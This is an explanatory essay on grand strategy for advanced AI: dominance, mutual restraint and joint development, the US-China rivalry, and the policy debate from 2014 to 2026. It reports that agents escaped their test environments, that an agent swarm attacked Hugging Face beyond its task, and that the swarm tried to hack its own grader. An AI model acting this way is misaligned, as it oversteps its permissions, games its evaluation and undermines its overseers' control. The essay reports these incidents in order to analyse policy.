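# Dominance, restraint or joint development: grand strategy for advanced AI

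## The three strategies and the assumptions that divide them

Grand strategy for advanced AI concerns what a state should do if it expects AI to decide the balance of power. A government that believes AI may soon outperform people at most work has to choose a strategy before the technology arrives. It can try to build the technology first and bargain from strength (dominance), agree with its rivals to hold back development (mutual restraint), or build the technology with them (joint development). Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI.

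Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in almost every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because engineers already use AI to help build AI, and progress could accelerate if each generation speeds up work on the next. Nobody knows when AI will reach either level. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but expert timelines have shortened quickly since then, and Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

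Much of the progress in AI so far has come from compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. This power comes mainly from specialised chips. For at least a decade, developers have found that more data and compute give steadily better systems, and many leaders of the top AI companies expect this to continue. If they are right, superintelligence could be three to five years away, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. Compute also matters to governments because chips are physical objects that a state can buy, count or try to keep from a rival.

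Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find some other way to collect the reward. The reward also depends on what the system does, not why it does it, so a system that behaves well in training might behave quite differently in use. A misaligned system can do harm without malice, and Stephen Hawking compared it to an engineer whose hydroelectric dam floods an anthill. The worst case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system.

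In a security dilemma, one state takes steps for its own safety, its rival feels less safe and responds, and both can end up in more danger. AI makes the problem harder because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capability the way spy satellites count missiles, and the tests for it are imprecise. Each side has to guess how strong the other is, and a nervous government will tend to guess high. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence, but they warn that it might feel compelled to start if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted.

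At the end of 2026 the United States is slightly ahead. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese developers, whose line-up keeps changing. The US government's test centre, CAISI, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the best models. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The Chinese newspaper China Daily (2026), in *China narrowing AI gap with US*, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A small difference in test scores can take months of work to close, so these figures conflict less than they seem to. The two governments are talking, and AI was on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the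 White House in September (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). But Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, judge that neither is ready to slow down.

### Dominance

A state that follows a dominance strategy seeks a lead in advanced AI large enough to let it set terms for everyone else. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration has since declared that it wants "global AI dominance". In the entente strategy, a version of dominance for allies, a coalition of democracies wins the lead and then offers other countries a share of the benefits on its terms.

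Fear drives the strategy at least as much as ambition does. A government may think it will face what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls "utter strategic subordination" if anyone else builds superintelligence first. It would then see building superintelligence first as its only protection.

Some supporters also make a safety argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by spending the time on alignment, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues find this plan unclear at the crucial points. It assumes that China would not attack before the lead became decisive, and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. The second assumption seems too optimistic to them because they see little concern in the current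 administration about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

Over the next year, a government that chose dominance would speed up construction of data centres and their power supply, and remove rules that slow its developers. It would also keep the best chips from its rival and guard its leading models against theft.

Seeking dominance can look like ordinary commercial competition, because the same companies build the same models in either case. But a trade ministry would be happy if its AI companies sold well around the world, even with a strong foreign competitor a few months behind them, while a government seeking dominance wants a lead that its rival cannot close in time. The two aims conflict over chip exports. Selling Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China is profitable, and Washington has allowed it under certain conditions, but a government that cared only about its lead would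 probably give up the money. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of export controls as evidence that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race.

### Mutual restraint

Mutual restraint is an agreement between rivals to slow, cap or stop the development of the most dangerous AI. In the mildest form, called pacing, the parties slow gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. The strictest proposals would halt frontier development worldwide.

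Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that restraint by both sides is the rational choice for each state in its own interest, so supporters of restraint do not have to assume that either government is generous. However, each side needs to be sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained, as Wagman (2026) states in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*.

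That condition separates mutual restraint from a unilateral pause, which people often confuse. If the United States stopped work on its own, China could keep going and catch up. With a lead of eight months, the United States could pause for about eight months before China caught up, if China's pace held steady. A longer pause would give the lead to a country that had promised nothing in return. Aschenbrenner's idea of using up a lead is a short unilateral pause that only the leading country can take. Under mutual restraint, each government limits itself because the other does, and can start again if the other cheats. "We can't slow down, because China won't" is a good objection to a unilateral pause, but it works against mutual restraint only with the further claim that China would refuse a deal or break one.

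In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks China would reject any pacing deal that left it permanently in second place. Salib therefore proposes that Washington be ready to threaten China with throttling, and give up the threat in exchange for a pacing deal that covers both countries. This borrows a tool from the dominance strategy, but uses it to reach a deal that would bind the United States too.

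A government that chose restraint would spend the next year negotiating. It would have to agree with its rival on what to limit, such as the amount of compute in a single training run, and start work on ways to check compliance. It could continue its own programme in the meantime. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* adds that if governments wait until everyone agrees on whether superintelligence is close, the time and goodwill needed for an agreement may have run out.

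### Joint development

Under joint development, rivals or many states build advanced AI in a shared project under shared control. The usual model is a pair of plans the United States put forward in 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch Plans, to place dangerous atomic work under an international authority. Some writers want a similar international monopoly for advanced AI. If it worked, no single country could win the race, so none would need to fear losing it. Rendall and colleagues note that these proposals face some of the obstacles that have long held up international control of atomic energy.

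A joint project would take more than a year to set up, but a government that wanted one could begin talks on where to put the data centres, who would supply the chips, how members would vote and who could switch the system off. It would also have to accept that its rival's scientists would learn what its own know. Joint development would still require verification, because each member would want to be sure that the others were not running a secret project at home.

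Joint development is easily confused with an exchange of safety research, which requires far less. Two countries can tell each other how to test a model for dangerous behaviour while each keeps its own models and goes on competing. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, defends this narrower cooperation. It argues that the United States has a national security interest in AI safety and can pursue it without trusting China, sharing its frontier models or slowing down. Rendall and colleagues also think that joint safety research might succeed where more ambitious plans fail, and it would make whoever deploys superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. It would not settle who builds or controls that superintelligence.

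### Five questions

People who disagree about strategy often start from different assumptions. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, give an example from within the American debate. Those who put frontier innovation first assume that breakthroughs will build on each other and be hard to copy, while those who would concentrate on spreading American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Most of the argument over dominance, restraint and joint development depends on five such assumptions.

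1. How dangerous is misaligned AI? In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That leaves a lot of researchers who did not. If the danger is small, restraint loses one of its main reasons, although a race could still make war more likely.

2. How fast will AI improve? William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up with no agreement to slow down. Sceptics reply that even a brilliant idea has to get through procurement and production before it changes anything. With very fast progress, a lead of a few months could become enormous. With slow progress, the rival has time to adapt.

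3. What is a lead worth? The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead great enough to let its holder dominate the world. Superintelligence might provide one by finding a rival's nuclear submarines, for instance, or by making missile defence leak-proof. The political scientist James Fearon expects that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and other analysts think spies would soon wipe out any advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise doubt that the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers.

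4. What does the rival intend? The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Yet China is certainly building stronger models as fast as it can manage, and the Associated Press (2026), in *China closes the technology gap with the U.S.*, describes both countries as racing even while they voice concern about the risks. Whether a race for better models is also a race for superintelligence is hard to tell from outside, and the answer could change.

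5. Can anyone check a deal? There is a technical side to this (could inspectors detect a violation?) and a political side (would governments let them in?). Even a good system of checks might not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will, in the long run, let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and counting specialised chips would then reveal much less.

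Changing one answer can change the strategy. A government might take misalignment seriously but think it has a tolerable chance of controlling what it builds. It might also expect fast progress, believe the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the others, and assume that its rival will cheat whenever it can avoid detection. If it also believes that nobody can verify compliance with an agreement, it should choose dominance, because a deal would constrain only the honest party and a lead would at least give it some time for safety work.

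If inspectors could catch a forbidden training run early enough for the government to restart its own programme before falling behind, the rival could no longer win the race by cheating. The government could then slow down without relying on the rival's honesty for its security, so it should try for mutual restraint. This holds even though the rival is no more trustworthy than before and superintelligence is just as valuable and dangerous.

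## How the debate developed from 2014 to 2026

### Early promises of cooperation

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the strategic problem to a wide readership when governments paid it little attention. Bostrom, then at Oxford, feared that rival teams would skimp on safety to finish first, and that the winner might impose its own aims on everybody else. He proposed a common good principle: superintelligence "should be developed only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The principle doesn't specify who should build it. A single company could comply, for example by adopting what Bostrom called a windfall clause, under which it would keep its profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and share anything above that with all of humanity. Because this promise costs a company almost nothing while its profits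 are far below the ceiling, there is good reason to ask for it early.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit worried about large-scale risks, held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI. Under the race-avoidance principle, teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Another principle restates Bostrom's common good principle and adds that superintelligence should not serve just one state or organisation. Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis signed the principles. Signatories did not have to define corner-cutting and faced no penalty for it.

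In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI made a more specific promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This commits OpenAI to give up a race, but OpenAI would decide whether the rival's values were good enough and its chances high enough. Two companies that each considered themselves the safer one could make the same promise and never stop competing. The clause also leaves OpenAI free to keep racing against a project it distrusts, which is probably the more dangerous kind of race.

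Most people who thought about superintelligence in these years favored cooperation. It also required few sacrifices, because AI companies earned little and no government expected to lose a war because of their work.

### Washington turns to rivalry

In July 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". In 2018 the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired.

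The commission's final report, in March 2021, warned that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It urged the government to double its spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion, and to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. The commissioners' main fear was that China would lead, but they also worried about accidents and wanted Washington to seek commitments from Russia and China that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

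By September 2022 the Biden administration wanted more than a two-generation lead. Jake Sullivan, its national security adviser, said that month that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. On 7 October the Commerce Department stopped American companies from selling China the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them.

This turn had little to do with new evidence about AI and more to do with a change in how Washington saw China. The chip controls came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so they cannot have been a reaction to it, and nobody had shown that Bostrom's worries about a race were mistaken. Officials were also asking who would have the better technology, and largely left aside the question raised at Asilomar of whether anyone would be able to control it.

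### Alarm in 2023, and the reaction to it

ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed minds about the technology itself. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it and launched an AI company, xAI, the same year. None of the leading labs paused. In May, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

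The evidence behind this alarm was mostly about capability. GPT-4 could do things that many researchers had not expected so soon, but no model had yet escaped its developers' control in any serious way. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense at the time for this reason. Models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra months. That is a fair point about alignment research, but a pause could also have given governments time to prepare, and that preparation didn't depend on how capable the models were.

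The Biden administration pursued restraint while also competing with China. In October 2023 it tightened the chip controls, because Nvidia had designed new chips that fell just inside the old limits. The same month, Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. On 1 November, at Bletchley Park in England, the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the declaration did not commit them to slowing down.

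In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) writes that worry about AI risk peaked in 2023 and 2024. Amodei thinks that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in that period, calling for extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and that a backlash was inevitable. By October 2024, Amodei was arguing for the entente strategy in another essay.

Party politics explains much of what came next. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. On the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model nearly as capable as the best American ones, and American technology shares fell sharply a week later. R1 gave people who already saw a race a striking new example, but it did not prompt the repeal, which the party had promised six months earlier.

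In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July. It describes the United States as being in a race for "global dominance". The race is partly for market share, because the plan predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. Most of the plan's measures would remove regulation, speed up the building of data centres or help American companies export whole AI systems to allies. It also calls for research on controlling AI and for government tests of national security risks in frontier models.

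### The quarrel between Anthropic and the White House

Anthropic had become the main corporate opponent of this approach. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Sacks complained that Anthropic had driven a wave of state regulation that hurt start-ups.

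Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) suggested that both sides might be hypocrites, since Sacks and several colleagues came from wealthy technology circles, while Anthropic voiced fear of AI but spent billions on advancing it. The journalist Reed Albergotti, however, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Amodei and the co-founder Jack Clark were sincere in their concern.

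The positions hardened over the next year. Amodei told *60 Minutes* that he was deeply uncomfortable with leaving companies to govern themselves, according to Fortune (2026), while Sacks warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. By August 2026 Sacks was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. Amodei replied that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would slow the frontier companies, including itself (Fortune, 2026). Amodei therefore wanted regulation long before September 2026, and the new demand that month was for slower progress.

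### September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had announced during the summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. In the worse incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and other targets unrelated to the task. Amodei adds that individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and that the swarm tried to hack the system grading its work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

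On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both companies, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that some people working on AI thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Fortune reported that more than 100 million people saw the posts overnight. Researchers had quit both companies over safety before, but this time colleagues who were staying agreed in public, including Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

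Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, called for pacing across the industry, starting with outside evaluators inside the companies and working up to an agreement with China. Amodei gave two reasons for the change of mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm would try to do, and Amodei warned that a swarm with the same aims and greater abilities might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

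Three rivals responded the same day. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, which he said had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He was the only one of the three to make a commitment, saying OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis was more guarded, saying the direction was correct but the details needed working through (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, 2026).

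Sacks, now chair of the President's council of science advisers, answered on 13 September. He said that the companies were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He told them to stop asking for a waiver of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and for an approval process that would replace product liability, the rules that make companies pay for harm their products do. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, the organisation Amodei had named as a possible evaluator. The cartel charge was a new version of the previous year's charge of regulatory capture. In an interview with CBS News for *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said the worry was "becoming a panic".

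Trump replied on Truth Social on 14 September. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he wrote, much as Putin had said in 2017. He said AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and called the warnings part of a "SICK conspiracy". In the same message, quoted in The New Daily's *Trump* (2026), he boasted of the "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power that the government already held over AI companies. Trump also rang Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was on stage and put the call on speaker. "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress," the audience heard, according to Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The same day, China's foreign ministry dismissed the American discussion as fear-mongering.

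### Evidence or self-interest

The case that evidence drove the change is strongest for Amodei. He reversed an earlier judgement about slowing down, and the essay gives the facts behind the reversal. The timing is also consistent with a response to evidence. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, and if Altman's "recent weeks" is accurate, OpenAI was discussing a slowdown before Coxon's posts made it awkward to stay silent. It is harder to say that Musk and Hassabis changed their minds, since both had signed warnings years earlier and kept building AI.

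The companies also had commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Even supposing the concern is genuine, Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. Albergotti had defended Anthropic's sincerity a year earlier but took a more commercial view in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026), which suggests that spending billions to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, consider the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

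Amodei's own essay partly supports the critics. It says coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and a slowdown that preserves the current ranking benefits whoever is ahead. But the attack on Hugging Face did happen, and a warning can be true even if the company giving it has a financial interest in it.

Actions that a company can take alone, and that have some downside for it, are better evidence of its motives. Admitting evaluators, for example, needs no change in the law and lets outsiders report embarrassing incidents. Altman partly conceded Sacks's point, saying that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to deal with safety. Joint limits on capability, however, might break antitrust law unless the government helps, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

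The administration's first response drew little on evidence on either side. Neither Trump's post nor Sacks's main argument addressed what the agents had done at Hugging Face, and both men were repeating positions they had held before the incident.

### What has happened since

OpenAI said it would match the evaluator pledge and would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). If safety is the real reason, the delay is the most expensive safety measure any of the companies has announced, but companies delay going public for many reasons. Musk and Hassabis had promised nothing comparable on 12 September, so xAI and Google DeepMind had less to carry out.

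Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a federal law that would make such evaluators compulsory and set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these rules voluntarily, but still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing partly that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In reply to Sacks on product liability, Amodei argued that companies should stay liable for harm they carelessly cause, but that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and endorses the passage making this last point.

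The White House has also moved a little. During Xi Jinping's visit in September, it agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It has since issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocates steps like embedded evaluators across the industry. Neither is a decision to slow down, but both are hard to reconcile with the claim that a clever president is a sufficient safeguard.

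Some supporters of restraint now think Amodei asks for too little. On 1 December, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States is serious. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead would allow without a deal.

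## Whether advanced AI is a superweapon or a general-purpose technology

When Trump wrote that "whoever wins AI, wins", he was treating AI as a race that one country can win outright, as the United States won the race to build the atomic bomb. In this superweapon framing, the finish line is usually AGI or superintelligence. The first country to cross it gains military power that its rivals cannot match and has time to use that power before they catch up, so coming second is worth very little.

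The other view compares AI to electricity. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because it kept improving for decades, was used in almost every industry and led people to invent other things that depended on it. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around electric motors. If AI is similar, the country that spreads it best through its industry and armed forces will gain most of the power, and that may not be the country that invents it.

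### The case for a superweapon

Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the fullest version of the superweapon framing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence would give its owner billions of automated scientists and engineers, working day and night and smarter than the best humans. If they worked on weapons, they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade, and robot factories could then mass-produce the results. Aschenbrenner thinks even a nuclear deterrent would probably not protect a country that had fallen behind.

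The main historical evidence for the superweapon view is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would do decades of research in that time. If AI improved itself very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

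The two armies also differed in skill and preparation. The military analyst Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that coalition weapons were so deadly partly because Iraqi units made basic mistakes. Some crews piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, but the piles didn't stop shells and showed gunners where to aim. The coalition had also spent years buying its weapons and training with them. Aschenbrenner admits that unknown obstacles could slow a superintelligent power down, but still expects armies without superintelligence to be hopelessly outclassed within years.

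The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024, five months after the essay. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its report, according to MeriTalk. By AGI, the commission meant systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". It wanted long-term contracts and money for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, rather than a secret government laboratory as the name might suggest. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment its highest priority rating, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders first.

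One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. That is plausible, but it is just as true of general-purpose technologies such as electricity. A country can also be first to exploit a technology invented elsewhere, so Helberg's claim is weak evidence that the United States needs to reach AGI first.

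### Where the comparison with the bomb breaks down

The Manhattan Project's scientists knew what they were trying to build, and they tested whether it worked by detonating a bomb in July 1945. There is no such test for AGI. Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) records that conference participants criticised the "AGI race" as ill-defined, and Rendall and colleagues note that a few people believe AGI has already arrived. If they are right, the race is already over and few people noticed. The lack of a clear definition is a problem for the commission, which asked Congress to fund a race to AGI by name. It matters less to Aschenbrenner, whose argument would hold for any AI that could do decades of weapons research in a few years.

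Getting the bomb first also gave the United States only a limited advantage. Its monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949, and in that time Stalin tightened his hold on eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin. A Lowy Institute commentary argues that AGI would be different because the winner's monopoly would be close to permanent. Each side would then have a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does. If that is right, AGI is more dangerous than the bomb. But Chinese models are perhaps eight or nine months behind American ones, and nobody has yet held a monopoly in AI for close to four years.

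### Diffusion theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, set out the main alternative to the superweapon view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that general-purpose technologies raise productivity late and across many industries, so the advantage goes to the country that adopts them most widely. Wide adoption depends less on a handful of brilliant inventors than on a large supply of ordinary engineers and on links between universities and companies that pass on what works. His account differs from older theories, which hold that a country rises by dominating a few new industries and collecting the profits while it has them to itself.

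Between 1870 and 1914, the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial power, even though Germany dominated the newest industries. German firms came to make nearly nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes, for example. Ding attributes America's rise mostly to machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that parts became interchangeable. Gunmakers used them first, followed by makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars.

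Britain had pioneered many of these tools, and American science was not especially strong, but the United States had more people who could put the tools to use. New colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and engineering societies agreed on standards for things like screw threads, which helped methods from one factory work in others. By 1907 American industry used roughly twice as much machinery per worker as British or German industry.

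If AI follows this pattern, governments are using the wrong measure of who is ahead when they compare the best models. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that the United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in areas other than frontier capability, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because Beijing's policy steers them there. However, Ding argued in an interview with The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies, and he doesn't conclude that China will win.

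The theory has two weak points when applied to AI. It explains economic power over decades, but a country could lose a war long before its better engineering schools made a difference. It also depends on skilled people being scarce. Unlike a machine tool or an electric motor, AGI would do skilled work itself, its owner could copy it, and it might help install itself in factories that could never have hired enough engineers.

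### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the lessons of diffusion to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects. They distinguish three stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and the decision by people and companies to adopt them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy even if the methods improve quickly. They reject the idea of a fast takeoff and call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They expect people to stay in control of AI and to spend a growing share of their work controlling it.

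Their emphasis has since shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still think that human and organisational change will set the pace, but they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They use medicine to show how they differ from both sides. Enthusiasts say superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow and ask how to speed them up.

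Some bottlenecks are choices, which weakens any forecast based on bottlenecks. In 2020 governments and companies took Covid-19 vaccines from a genetic sequence to public use in under a year, when vaccines had usually taken many years. A government that thought it was about to lose a war would probably cut its procurement rules even faster, but it would still need time to build factories and test missiles.

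### What AI did in 2026

Code-breaking is the use of AI that comes closest to a superweapon. A country that can secretly read its rival's messages has an advantage until the rival finds out, and AI can now find the weaknesses that make this possible. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. Working with one researcher, an Anthropic model effectively halved HAWK's key strength in 60 hours, for about $100,000. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to their findings on cryptography.

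These advantages may not last long. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack. In September, engineers at two companies broke the public record for factoring RSA numbers within 16 days of each other. Much of the older encryption in use relies on these numbers. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026), the engineers' AI agents had adapted open-source software and run it on idle machines, so others could do much the same. But slow diffusion can help the attacker. Banks and ministries take years to replace their encryption, and until they finish, anyone who knows about a weakness can still use it.

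A recent result in mathematics gives some support to Aschenbrenner's idea of automated scientists. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). But OpenAI's lead did not give it lasting control of the subject. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that did not need the outside force on the fluid that OpenAI's solution had required.

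Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked this way and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Weapons research probably falls in between, since a simulation can check part of a design but someone eventually has to build and test the weapon.

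In the war on Iran that began in February, AI looked much more like a general-purpose technology than a superweapon. Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017, so this speed followed nine years of fitting AI into a military that already had the aircraft and missiles. Some of the failures also came from how the military used AI. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. But Iran was a much weaker opponent, so the war is little guide to how much a lead in AI would help against China.

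The economist Jason Furman expects that being first will matter only in some areas (Sweet 2026, *Who'll win AI race?*). The record of 2026 fits his view better than it fits the view that advanced AI is purely a superweapon or purely a general-purpose technology. Being first mattered in code-breaking, at least for a while, but in mathematics it mostly brought credit.

### Which strategy each framing supports

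The usual argument for dominance is that advanced AI would be a superweapon, and Aschenbrenner rejects a safety treaty because he thinks the reward for breaking out of it would be too tempting. But the atomic bomb also led the United States to propose international control in 1946. A government that sees advanced AI as a superweapon but doubts it could control the technology has good reason to seek restraint or joint development.

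Seeing AI as a technology like electricity favours a strategy closer to ordinary competition. A government would train engineers, build power stations, help small companies adopt AI and sell its systems abroad. It would see less point in keeping chips from its rival. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* warns that withholding chips now will only speed up China's search for alternatives.

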